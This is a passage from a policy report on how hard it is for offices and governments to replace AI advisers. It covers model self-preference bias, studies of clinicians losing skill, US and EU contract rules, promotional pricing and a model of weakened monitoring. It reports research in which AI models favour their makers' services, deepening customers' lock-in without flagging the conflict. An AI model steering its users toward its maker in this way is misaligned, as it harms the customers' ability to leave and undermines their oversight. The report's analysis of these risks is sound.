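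This has an innocent reason, since a programmer might also prefer one company's services throughout a project to avoid several accounts and bills. Catal and colleagues therefore compared the models with controls that had started from the same company's service in the same scenario. Four of the five models they could compare stayed with their makers more often than the controls did, by 30 to 47 percentage points. For the fifth, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the difference was only 2.4 points.

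In another version of the test, three of the models wrote the first file without seeing the later tasks, so they could not plan the whole project around one company. They still stayed with their makers for 66 to 87% of the later choices. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate fell from 94.6% to 75.5% in this comparison, which suggests that planning ahead explained some of its tendency to stay with its maker, but not most of it.

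The experiment covers only Python code and 20 kinds of service, and newer models may behave differently. The controls can't fully correct for differences in how good or well documented the services are. The researchers also examined only the code and didn't follow any real project to find out what a later move would cost.

### How an adviser can make itself harder to replace

A company whose code uses Google's file storage can still quickly replace Gemini with Claude. The bias that Catal and colleagues measured would mostly make it harder to leave the model maker's other services. But some of their scenarios involved AI services, and in those cases the bias would also make it harder to change AI suppliers.

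Suppose a ministry asks its AI adviser to build a search tool for two million old documents. The adviser picks its maker's embedding service, which turns each document into a list of numbers so the tool can find texts with similar meanings. Lists from different companies' services aren't comparable, so a new supplier would have to process all two million documents again. The adviser then adds its maker's model to summarise the results. Each choice works well and may be the best available, but a year later the ministry can't drop the supplier without rebuilding its search tool.

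Small choices like these can add up to a lot of extra work when a business changes suppliers. With a bias of 39 points, about 39 more files in every hundred would use the maker's services than if one of the controls had written them. If each took two days to convert, the office would need an extra 78 days of work per hundred files before it could leave, although nobody had decided to depend more on that supplier.

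All of this could happen without the adviser intending to stay. Catal and colleagues stress that their results aren't evidence of intent. One possible cause is that a maker's training data contain more examples of its own services, though the experiment didn't test for causes. If a human consultant recommended their own firm's products, the client could see the conflict of interest and allow for it, but an AI adviser's choice might be a single line in a file that nobody reads.

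An AI adviser can also become harder to replace just by being useful. An office that asks it to improve a prompt will probably test the new wording on the same system and keep whatever works best. After a hundred rounds of this, the prompts may be so well suited to that system's quirks that they work badly on a rival. The rival would then do worse in a trial, even if it would have done just as well with prompts written for it.

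In the same experiment, the researchers gave three of the models a first file that already used a particular company's service, or named that company in the request. The later files mostly followed that choice, even if the company competed with the model's maker, though the effect was stronger for the maker's own services. As a precaution, an office could therefore choose the first service itself, preferably one that several suppliers' models can work with, before it lets the adviser build the rest.

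## Whether people can resume the work after relying on AI

Returning to human advice, the deepest level of dismissal, works only if somebody can still do the job. Pentagon staff who lost access to Claude did some of their work in Excel, but nobody published a measure of how well they did it. The most careful measurements come from medicine, where experienced doctors in Poland seemed to get worse at finding precancerous growths within months of starting to use AI assistance.

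### Detection rates at four Polish centres

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera on a flexible tube through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can analyse the video and mark anything suspicious on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four centres that installed such a system in late 2021 as part of a larger trial. The system then turned on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

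The main comparison was between 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI system arrived and 648 done without it in the three months after. Nineteen doctors did them all. Each had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies before AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards, on days without AI. The drop of 6.0 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so the true change could be slight or very large. Chance alone would produce a gap this big less than 1% of the time. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per colonoscopy barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), but doctors found too few for a reliable comparison.

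Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the AI system become less motivated and focused when they work without it. If so, the problem is inattention more than lost skill, and attention might recover much faster than skill would.

### What else changed that winter

Nobody randomly assigned doctors to be exposed to AI, so anything else that changed in those months could have caused the drop. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists time trends, the season and a different mix of patients as remaining explanations.

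Budzyń and colleagues answered some of these objections. The later group included more men and more sedated patients, both of which should have raised the detection rate. The later patients were also slightly younger, which should have lowered it, but exposure to AI was still linked to lower detection after adjustment for age and sex. They chose a short study period because doctors with decades of practice are unlikely to change much in six months for unrelated reasons.

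Workload is harder to rule out. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. People who had been waiting may have differed from those seen earlier in ways that age and sex don't capture, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. The researchers also had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they couldn't check whether anyone was rushing.

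Even on days with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, which is lower than their unaided rate before the system arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials overstated the benefits of AI because they compared it with unaided doctors whom AI had already made worse. But detection fell both with and without AI, which could also have happened if the later patients had fewer adenomas.

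The drop was also uneven. The rate for the five women among the doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the fourteen men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Centres that started with high rates also fell the most, but the researchers acknowledge that unusually high rates tend to fall on their own.

In December 2025 the journal printed several letters about the study. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter that shares the study's title, preferred the term "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably spots polyps, doctors may put less effort into spotting them and more into exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do next. They thought this was unsafe only if hospitals let doctors' remaining skill fall below the level needed when the tool fails. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their work was meant to generate hypotheses,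 and that the field still needed trials to establish whether the effect was real.

### Norway and Japan

A Norwegian trial came closer to testing what happens when an institution stops using its AI adviser. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

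| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the system than before getting it. The inexperienced doctors kept some of their gain, but in the adjusted analysis, AI accounted for almost none of that. By then they were treating different patients, and they would have improved anyway over the nearly year and a half that had passed on average.

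Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, and the rest of the Norwegian team think the difference in timing may explain the different results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. A drop in attention might therefore wear off once doctors know that AI won't be there to help. If so, an office that stopped using its AI adviser would do worse for a few weeks and then recover, though nobody has tracked such a recovery week by week.

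The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a smaller loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two. These doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it, in which case removing it wouldn't have hurt their performance. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 colonoscopies or fewer after the AI was removed.

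*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one Japanese hospital for three years after it put AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms. Unaided detection didn't decline. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas kept improving even in the rooms without AI, and the weaker ones showed no significant change. Over three years, doctors could improve for many other reasons, and these gains could hide a loss caused by AI.

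Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, also noticed that doctors in the Japanese data found invasive cancer in 1.8% of patients without AI and 0.7% with it, perhaps because the system drew their attention to trivial growths. Okumura's *Reply to Henry and East* points out that these cancers averaged about 2 cm across, too large for AI to make much difference, so the two groups probably differed. The reply also concedes that the studies of deskilling are too varied to settle the question.

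Together, the three studies make a lasting loss of skill seem less likely than the Polish figures alone did. They don't rule out a modest loss while doctors switch between working with and without AI.

### Reading, writing and legal analysis after AI

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments on tasks closer to policy advisers' work, which is mostly reading, reasoning and writing. In one, people answered five reading-comprehension questions with or without GPT-5, then everyone answered three more alone. People who had used GPT-5 got 76% of those three right, compared with 89% for people who had never had it. They also skipped 8% of the questions, compared with 1% for the others.

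In two experiments on fractions, people who had used AI later gave fewer correct answers than people who had not. The gap was smaller in the better designed experiment, which tested people's ability beforehand. AI users there got 71% right, against 77% for the others, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they skipped problems. The 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers scored lowest, at 65%. Those who had asked for hints scored 76%, about the same as people without AI. But people chose how to use the system, so those who asked for answers may have been less interested to begin with.

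These sessions lasted about 15 minutes, the test came straight afterwards, and there was no penalty for a wrong answer. An analyst whose minister is waiting for a paper has more reason to persist. The experiments are better evidence of how quickly people come to expect help than of how much they forget over years.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found the opposite with 211 undergraduates. Each had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students who were allowed to use AI scored 7.2 points higher on a test they then took unaided. A week later, again without AI, they scored 3.9 points higher on another test and wrote better essays. Most of the AI users had asked for explanations. The few who mainly had the AI write for them handed in better first essays, but that advantage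 was gone a week later.

A trial with law students also found a benefit. According to University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights*, students who had used AI to pull together legal materials did better on a later analysis that everyone wrote without it. The blog Midwest Frontier AI says the trial had about 100 students and that the comparison group also used AI, but only for final edits. The law school suggests that the students who used AI earlier had better material to build on. If so, they may not have become better lawyers, and the advantage might disappear with a new case.

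Whether people do the work better or worse after losing access to AI seems to depend on what they used it for. An office whose analysts write their own drafts and question the AI about them is probably better prepared to resume the work than one whose analysts forward the AI's drafts. But most offices buy an AI adviser to save time, and forwarding its drafts saves more time.

### People who forgot, people who never learned and jobs that are gone

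The clearest case of workers forgetting skills involves older software that did not use AI. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When their firm took it away, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), a study of the firm, warns that workers and managers may both fail to notice such a loss. Rinta-Kahila (2024) reports that the accounting manager still thought the software highly beneficial and blamed the loss on complacency. The accountants had at least done the tasks before, so they had skills to relearn.

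Newcomers who rely on AI may never learn the work. Lenharo also reports a trial at Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz about what they had just done, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. Contractor and Reyes mention a study of patent lawyers in which using an AI drafting tool improved senior lawyers' later unaided work but not juniors', perhaps because the seniors knew enough to learn from the drafts.

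In medicine, this question is still open. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pools five trials and says the priority for research is how using AI during training affects later unaided work. Simar Bajaj, a medical student, and Joseph Sakran, a trauma surgeon, warn in an article reported by 凤凰网's *专家警示医学生过度依赖AI* (2026) that although a doctor who has forgotten how to reason may recover the ability, one who never learned may not.

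Ordinary staff turnover gradually reduces the share of people who have done the work without AI. Suppose 15% of an office's analysts leave each year, whatever their length of service, and their replacements learn the job with AI. After five years, 44% of the staff would have done the work without it (0.85⁵), and after ten years, 20%. Returning to human advice could therefore go from unpleasant in the second year to impossible in the tenth, even if no individual had forgotten anything.

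Posts can disappear as well. Rinta-Kahila expects AI to take over basic tasks that used to go to people early in their careers. If a ministry stops hiring junior staff to summarise its papers, it has nobody to take that work back, even if its senior officials are still highly skilled. It also loses the people who would have become senior officials. Practice can't help when the posts are gone, so the ministry would need money to restore them and then years to fill them and train the new staff. There is much less evidence on vanished posts than on fading skills, probably because it is easier to test people than to study jobs that no longer exist.

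Some lost skills turn out not to matter. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade says he used to worry that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, they don't need to. This reassures a hospital that expects to keep its robots, but not an institution that wants to be able to stop using its AI.

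### Practice without AI

Pilots face a similar problem with the autopilot. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and two co-authors cite research showing that heavy automation has weakened pilots' manual flying. The US Federal Aviation Administration advises pilots to regularly switch off the autopilot and fly by hand. For the same reason, Bajaj and Sakran want medical trainees to handle some cases without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues propose that doctors have scheduled "AI-off" practice and that hospitals audit performance with and without AI separately.

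The aviation advice shows that a safety regulator takes the problem seriously, but it doesn't show how much practice is enough. Mori told Lenharo that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

The Polish study gives some reason to doubt that time without AI is enough by itself to preserve skills. After the system arrived, the doctors still did 648 of their 1,382 diagnostic colonoscopies without it, which is far more practice than any office would schedule. If AI caused the drop, it did so despite that practice. The Japanese doctors also worked both with and without AI and didn't decline, so the evidence doesn't rule out that such practice helps.

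People may also need feedback to resume the work well. A doctor who overlooks an adenoma on a day without AI usually never finds out. Bajaj and Sakran describe how trainees used to struggle to list the possible diagnoses and learned from the ones they left out. An office could copy this by having an analyst summarize a set of papers alone before reading the AI's summary of them. The analyst would see what they had missed, and the office would learn how well its people can still do the job. This takes longer than either method alone, so a manager would have to set aside time for it.

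### From colonoscopy to policy advice

The six-point drop shouldn't be used as an estimate for a ministry or an intelligence agency. Spotting adenomas takes continuous attention to a moving picture, and a missed growth is off the screen in seconds. An analyst can reread a report, ask a colleague and sleep on it, so a lapse of attention should do less damage. But the colonoscopy system only highlights possible growths, and the doctor does the rest. An AI adviser may choose the evidence, weigh it and write the conclusion, which leaves the analyst with much less of the job to practise.

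A decline in advisers' skill would also be far harder to detect than a decline in doctors'. Doctors send the suspected adenomas they remove to a laboratory, so they soon know what they found. But it still takes about 820 colonoscopies in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 28.4% to 22.4% in the share that find an adenoma. An office that makes 50 checkable forecasts a year would need more than 16 years to make that many in each period, and by then most of the staff would have changed.

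An office can still look for a large decline by taking the AI away from a randomly chosen half of its analysts for a month and asking experienced readers to grade both halves' papers without knowing who had the AI. With 60 or so papers from each half, a serious fall in quality would probably show. If the office has had an AI adviser for years, it should also record who learned the work before the system arrived, because a good average could depend on a few people close to retirement.

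## Contract and legal rules for keeping AI systems replaceable

Laws and standard contracts can require some of the precautions that a busy office may otherwise neglect, such as testing its analysts without AI or keeping its own copies of its prompts. They can also give customers rights that would be hard to negotiate once they depended on a supplier. The United States has done this mostly through the terms on which federal agencies buy AI. The European Union has a law on leaving cloud services that also protects private customers.

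### What US agencies must ask of suppliers

The main American rules are in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) known as M-25-22. It replaced OMB's *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), which the Biden administration had issued about six months earlier. M-25-22 seems not to have been replaced since, and draft contract terms from another agency still relied on it in March 2026.

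M-25-22 tells agencies to include terms in their AI contracts that reduce the risk of switching becoming "cost-prohibitive". OMB leaves the exact wording to each agency but names several protections:

- The supplier passes on its knowledge of the system.
- The agency can move its data and models elsewhere.
- The agency has rights to code and models produced under the contract.
- The supplier is open about its licences and prices.

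Several other provisions would help an agency leave its supplier, although OMB wrote them partly for other reasons. When agencies test a system independently, they must use their own data, which must resemble the real work as closely as possible and be withheld from the supplier. An agency that has built such a test can quickly run it on a rival's model. Contracts must also bar suppliers from using an agency's non-public prompts and answers to train commercial models without the agency's consent. Otherwise the present supplier could improve its model using the agency's cases, which no rival has seen.

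OMB encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before the supplier deploys it, or that the supplier restore the old version if the new one fails. Agencies should also decide in advance, where practicable, what would make them stop using a system. Once an agency has decided not to renew a contract, it should agree with the supplier on the format of its data, when access will end and how to transfer everything, but it will have only the rights it negotiated at the start.

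The rules apply to contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, 180 days after the memorandum, and to older contracts when an agency renews or extends them. They don't apply to the intelligence agencies or to AI bought for national security systems, so they probably wouldn't have covered Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks. They also exempt ordinary commercial products with some AI inside, such as a word processor that suggests text. An office could come to rely on such a feature without anyone considering how to replace it. M-25-22 also doesn't require agencies to keep staff who can do the work themselves, so it makes it easier to change versions or suppliers but does little to help agencies return to human advice.

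Separate OMB guidance on language models makes it easier for agencies to drop a system for bad behaviour. According to Mondaq's *In Bid to Ban Woke AI, White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, agencies must require certain disclosures from suppliers and should identify which are important enough to justify ending a contract if the supplier refuses to correct a failure.

### The General Services Administration's contract clause

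The General Services Administration (GSA) sets standard contract terms that can apply to many agencies at once. It published the first draft of an AI clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March, a week after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude.

The draft gave the government ownership of its prompts, the system's answers and any customised models. Suppliers had to provide tools to export all this, including conversation histories and uploaded documents, in open formats with enough structure for another system to rebuild it. They also had to make a reasonable effort to let agencies use the old and new versions side by side before withdrawing the old one, for at least 30 days if the new version was major or 15 days if it was minor.

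Owning a customised model is of limited use because the supplier kept ownership of the base model, and a fine-tuned version of Claude or GPT can't run without the model it modifies. The draft also required suppliers to delete the government's data and customised models when a contract ended, unless the government directed otherwise. That protects confidential material, but an agency would lose its prompts if it forgot to export them first.

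GSA revised the clause twice. The table is based on GSA's first draft and two accounts of the later versions: Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, and Will (2026), *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government's right to suspend use | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | At any time |
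| Supplier's liability for removal costs | Reasonable costs, with no stated cap | Reasonable costs, up to a cap the contracting officer sets | At most 25% of the order |
| Supplier's duty to keep answers factual | "Commercial efforts" | Must ensure it | "Reasonable efforts" |

The supplier owes removal costs only if the agency ends the contract for cause, meaning that the supplier broke its terms. Suppose an order is worth $2 million and removing the system costs $900,000. A supplier at fault would pay at most $500,000 of that, while an agency that left for a better adviser would pay the full $900,000.

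The final clause took effect on 19 October as a class deviation, which lets GSA depart from its usual regulations before making a formal rule. Contracting officers may add the clause to existing contracts. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, by the law firm Wiley, it overrides conflicting terms of service and covers document tools in which a language model is a material feature. Wiley's description of the final clause doesn't mention the export rules or the 30-day overlap, so an agency that wants either should check its own contract.

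### Policy choices made in purchasing contracts

The March draft also gave the government a licence to use AI systems for any lawful purpose and barred those systems from refusing requests because of a supplier's policies. The Pentagon had demanded much the same from Anthropic. GSA dropped both terms in June after suppliers objected, according to Pullin and colleagues, and limited the licence to the purposes of each contract.

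Whether a company may refuse the government a lawful use of its AI is a public policy question, and GSA first tried to answer it for civilian agencies in a purchasing clause. Goodwin and Salem (2026), in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?*, expect agencies to make policy through purchasing more often as they come to depend on AI. In their view, once a system does part of the deciding, the important policy question becomes how an agency configures and uses it, which officials settle mainly when they buy it.

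They object because formal rulemaking has safeguards that purchasing mostly lacks. An agency making a rule normally has to publish its proposal and take public comments, and it needs career officials to do much of the work. Political appointees can dominate a purchase more easily. Losing career officials also matters to Congress, because those officials can warn it about a new use of AI before there is a law covering that use.

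GSA's clause only partly supports this. GSA took two rounds of public comments, one of which drew more than 75 responses, and changed the clause substantially. But it put the final version into use before the formal rulemaking that is supposed to follow. Consultation in purchasing may therefore depend more on an agency's willingness than it does in rulemaking.

Goodwin and Salem give two further reasons why Claude is hard to remove from government. First, it runs inside products from Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon, so an agency could cancel its own Claude contract and still receive Claude's answers through another company. Second, no one can reliably identify which government software Claude Code helped write. The second problem is smaller for an agency that only wants to change advisers, because finished code still runs without the model.

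One proposal is that, in the short term, Congress should either ban suppliers from providing AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, or require the Pentagon to certify that it isn't using AI for those purposes. In the longer term, career officials would design and build the government's AI tools. That would make the government less dependent on companies, but the tools would be hard to maintain or replace if the engineers who built them left.

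### The EU's Data Act

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives customers of "data processing services" (roughly, cloud services) a right to switch suppliers or move the work onto their own machines. The contract can't require more than two months' notice, and the supplier must then normally complete the move within 30 days. If 30 days is technically unfeasible, the supplier must explain why and may take up to seven months. The customer also gets at least 30 days after the move to retrieve its data.

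Until 12 January 2027, suppliers may charge no more for a switch than it costs them, including the cost of transferring data out. From that date, they may not charge for switching at all. The ban doesn't cover ordinary fees or penalties for ending a contract early, so a customer that signed for three years could still owe a penalty for leaving in the first year.

The charge for moving data is probably a small part of the cost of replacing an AI adviser. The agency described at the start of this report would gain $4.5 million by switching suppliers, but switching would cost it $6 million. If the old supplier's charges for moving data made up $200,000 of that cost, abolishing them would leave $5.8 million, and the agency would still stay.

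The law defines a data processing service as computing that customers use on demand over a network, from a shared pool that can easily grow or shrink. The definition doesn't mention AI, but it appears to cover Claude or GPT running on a supplier's servers. It doesn't cover an open model running on the customer's own computers.

A customer can take its inputs, outputs and other data generated by its use, but not material protected as the supplier's intellectual property or trade secrets. The customer should therefore be able to take prompts and conversation histories, but not the model's parameters. Stored memory probably counts as the customer's, because it comes from the customer's use. The law is less clear about a model fine-tuned on the customer's examples, because it combines the customer's data with the supplier's parameters.

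Suppliers of basic infrastructure, such as rented servers, must take reasonable steps to help a customer who switches get comparable results from the new service. Suppliers of other services mainly have to provide open interfaces and export the data in a common machine-readable format. A ministry could therefore take ten thousand prompts to a rival supplier, but neither supplier would have to make them work with the new system.

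In November 2025 the European Commission proposed looser switching rules for heavily customised services and smaller suppliers under contracts signed by 12 September 2025. The proposal would keep the ban on switching charges. The exemption for customised services could matter for AI advisers, because a system is likely to be harder to replace the more its supplier has adapted it to one office.

### One-dollar AI and what came after

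None of these rules stops a supplier from making its product almost free at first. Under OneGov, a programme through which GSA negotiates for all federal agencies, Google offered Gemini for $0.47 per agency for a year. Anthropic charged $1 per user for Claude (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). By August 2026, savings from OneGov deals, which also cover other software, had exceeded $1.6 billion (Robles, 2026, *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B*). This figure overstates the benefit if it includes products that agencies would not have bought at the usual price.

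The offers then began to expire. In September OpenAI agreed to a new deal through 2028 that charges by usage (Will, 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). In October Anthropic replaced its $1 price with a 40 percent discount on usage, with no minimum purchase. Google's offer expired on 15 November, and Google extended its deal for at least the second time (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*).

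Farrell and Klemperer's two-period model predicts low opening prices followed by higher ones when customers face switching costs. An agency with 5,000 staff who each use $30 of Claude a month at list price would have paid $5,000 under the $1 offer. With a 40 percent discount, the same use would cost $18 × 5,000 × 12 = $1.08 million a year. If the agency has built its routines around Claude by then, it may pay that price even though it would never have chosen Claude at that price initially. Wilkinson writes that agencies were already contending with "dependency on promotional pricing".

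Charging by use also makes the bill harder to predict. The research firm Forrester warns that a few heavy users can account for much of the cost. These are probably the people who have built the most work around the system.

The best argument for the cheap deals is that they let agencies try several suppliers at once. An agency could run Claude and Gemini side by side for a year with almost no licence fees, learn which was better at each task and have an alternative when one supplier raised its price. The later terms also look fairly mild, given that the suppliers had supposedly trapped these customers. Anthropic's new deal has no minimum spending, and M-25-22 suggests favouring suppliers that don't set minimums because they encourage agencies to concentrate their purchases.

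Which argument is right depends on what agencies did during the year of low prices. An agency that tested three systems on the same work gained bargaining power, while one that gave everybody the first system on offer mostly got its staff used to that system. All three suppliers stayed in OneGov when their opening terms ended, but that shows little about lock-in because the deals weren't exclusive, so GSA could keep one supplier without dropping another. The number of agencies that stopped using a product when they had to pay for it would be better evidence.

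Dropping a supplier doesn't always last. The Department of Health and Human Services announced in March that it would disable Claude, but by late October it had made a sole-source (no-bid) award to Anthropic.

### How switching costs can weaken monitoring

A locked-in customer may pay more, but it may also stop checking the supplier's work. That is what happens in Burnat and Davidson's July 2026 model, whose main variables are:

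- *t*, auditability: how easy the supplier makes it to check the system
- *e*, mitigation: how much the supplier does to prevent harm
- *m*, monitoring: how closely the customer watches the system
- *s*, the cost of switching
- Δ, independent auditing: the extra risk of a penalty that outside auditors create

The supplier first chooses *t* and *e*. The customer sees both choices, decides whether to adopt the system and then chooses *m*. Harm may then occur. A regulator can penalise the supplier only if there is usable evidence of the harm, and more auditability and monitoring make such evidence more likely.

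The model divides the value of any compensation or other remedy the customer could win by 1 + *s*. The customer increases its monitoring until a little more would cost as much as it was worth. In the worked example, where the chance of harm without mitigation is 0.6 and the required auditability is 0.2, this happens when

*m* = (0.6 − *e*) × exp(−0.2 − *m*) / (1 + *s*)

The supplier provides only the auditability that purchasers require, because more would be costly and would expose it to more penalties. It increases mitigation until the cost of a little more equals the penalties it would avoid:

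*e* = 1 − exp(−0.2 − *m*) / (1 + *m*) + Δ

When *s* is 9, the customer gets a tenth of the remedy it would have with free switching. It hardly monitors, and the chance of usable evidence is 0.21. When *s* is 1, the customer gets half the remedy and monitors more, so the chance rises to 0.26.

By the same two equations, without independent auditing, the probability of harm is about 0.42 if switching is impossible and about 0.21 with *s* at zero. Removing the switching cost would therefore only halve the harm in this example, whereas independent auditing with Δ of about 0.42 would eliminate it at any switching cost. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that portability rules can't replace outside checks.

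The result depends heavily on the assumption that customers monitor to obtain a remedy. An office also checks its AI adviser's work to avoid acting on a mistake, and it might check more carefully if it knew it couldn't leave. The model also treats the switching cost as fixed, although a supplier can raise it and a careful customer can lower it. It assumes that there is only one supplier, that everyone knows how risky the system is, and that nobody builds a reputation. Burnat and Davidson acknowledge these simplifications and present their results as hypotheses to test.

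Another simplification probably makes lock-in look less harmful than it is. In the model, the supplier can lose money through penalties but not by losing the customer. For ordinary bad advice, such as a poor forecast, there is usually no regulator or fine, so the supplier's main reason to improve is that the customer might leave.

### Customer-held prompts and records

The cheapest precaution is for the office to keep its own copies of its prompts, instructions and important answers. The copies help when the system's version changes, and even more when the office changes supplier, because it can't then lose the material through a dispute or a missed deadline. They help less if the office returns to human advice, though staff who take over would at least know what the system had been asked to do.

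Keeping copies mostly takes staff time, since somebody has to update them whenever a prompt changes. A single file of a ministry's questions and worries also needs good security. The time saved is limited. The Pentagon's prompts, for example, still needed rewriting and testing for new models. No one seems to have measured how much time customer-held copies save.

An office should also keep its test cases, with correct answers written by people. Without them, it could move every prompt to a new supplier in an afternoon but have no quick way to tell which ones had stopped working.

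### A second supplier in live use

Giving a second supplier some of the real work every week makes switching suppliers much easier, because the second supplier already has security approval and staff have some experience with its system. The second system can also cover the gap if the first supplier retires a version at short notice. Using two suppliers doesn't prepare anyone to work without AI, and it may make that preparation seem unnecessary.

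The office has to maintain two contracts and two sets of prompts, and it may lose a volume discount. After January 2027, EU customers who use two cloud services in parallel may still have to pay for moving data between them, though only at cost.

The evidence for this measure is encouraging but indirect. The Pentagon turned to several suppliers after relying on one model. But most businesses on Azure that used several models still gave nearly all the work to one. A supplier that handles only easy or experimental requests hasn't shown that it can take over the hard ones. To test the second supplier on hard work too, the office could send it every fifth paper, whatever the subject. This would also let the office compare the two suppliers fairly.

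### Fixed terms with rebidding

A contract that expires and goes out to competing bids mainly makes it easier to change suppliers. It can also make it easier to return to human advice if the system switches off at the end of the term unless someone outside the office approves a new contract. As with the ten-year limit on FBI directors, nobody has to prove that the adviser failed in order to replace it.

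Rebidding takes months of work and can lead to a bad change of supplier, as it did for two of the agencies in GAO's study. The office may also pick the same supplier again and change nothing, as agencies tended to do in Greenstein's data. The OneGov deals, too, ended in new terms with the same companies.

A short contract term is useful only if the office starts the replacement early enough. The Pentagon needed about seven months to replace Claude. An office that expected to take as long would have to choose a new supplier by the fifth month of a one-year contract, which leaves little time to judge the current one. For a system with many workflows built around it, a two- or three-year term would be more realistic, with the decision to renew or replace it due nine months before the end.

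### Rehearsed exits

In a rehearsed exit, the office turns off its AI adviser on a planned date and does the work another way for a day or a week. Depending on what replaces the adviser, the rehearsal can prepare the office for a new version, a new supplier or a return to human advice. Of the four measures, only this one directly tests whether people can still do the job.

It also disrupts the most work, and some of the papers written that week may be worse. An office can limit the damage by rehearsing with a few tasks at a time. Suppose it has 240 workflows, picks 12 at random and needs 90 hours to get them running on another supplier's model. At that rate, moving all 240 would take roughly 1,800 hours. The choice has to be random because staff asked to volunteer a workflow will usually offer an easy one.

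That estimate may be the most valuable result of a rehearsal, because without one an office may well underestimate the work, as the sites in GAO's study did. A rehearsal could also uncover homemade tools like those Pentagon staff had built.

There is still no direct evidence that rehearsals work for AI advisers. The closest cases are unplanned, such as the Pentagon staff who went back to Excel. The colonoscopy studies have mixed results on whether practice without AI preserves skill. An office could gather better evidence by running the same exercise every year on similar work and recording how long it took and how many mistakes reached the decision-maker.
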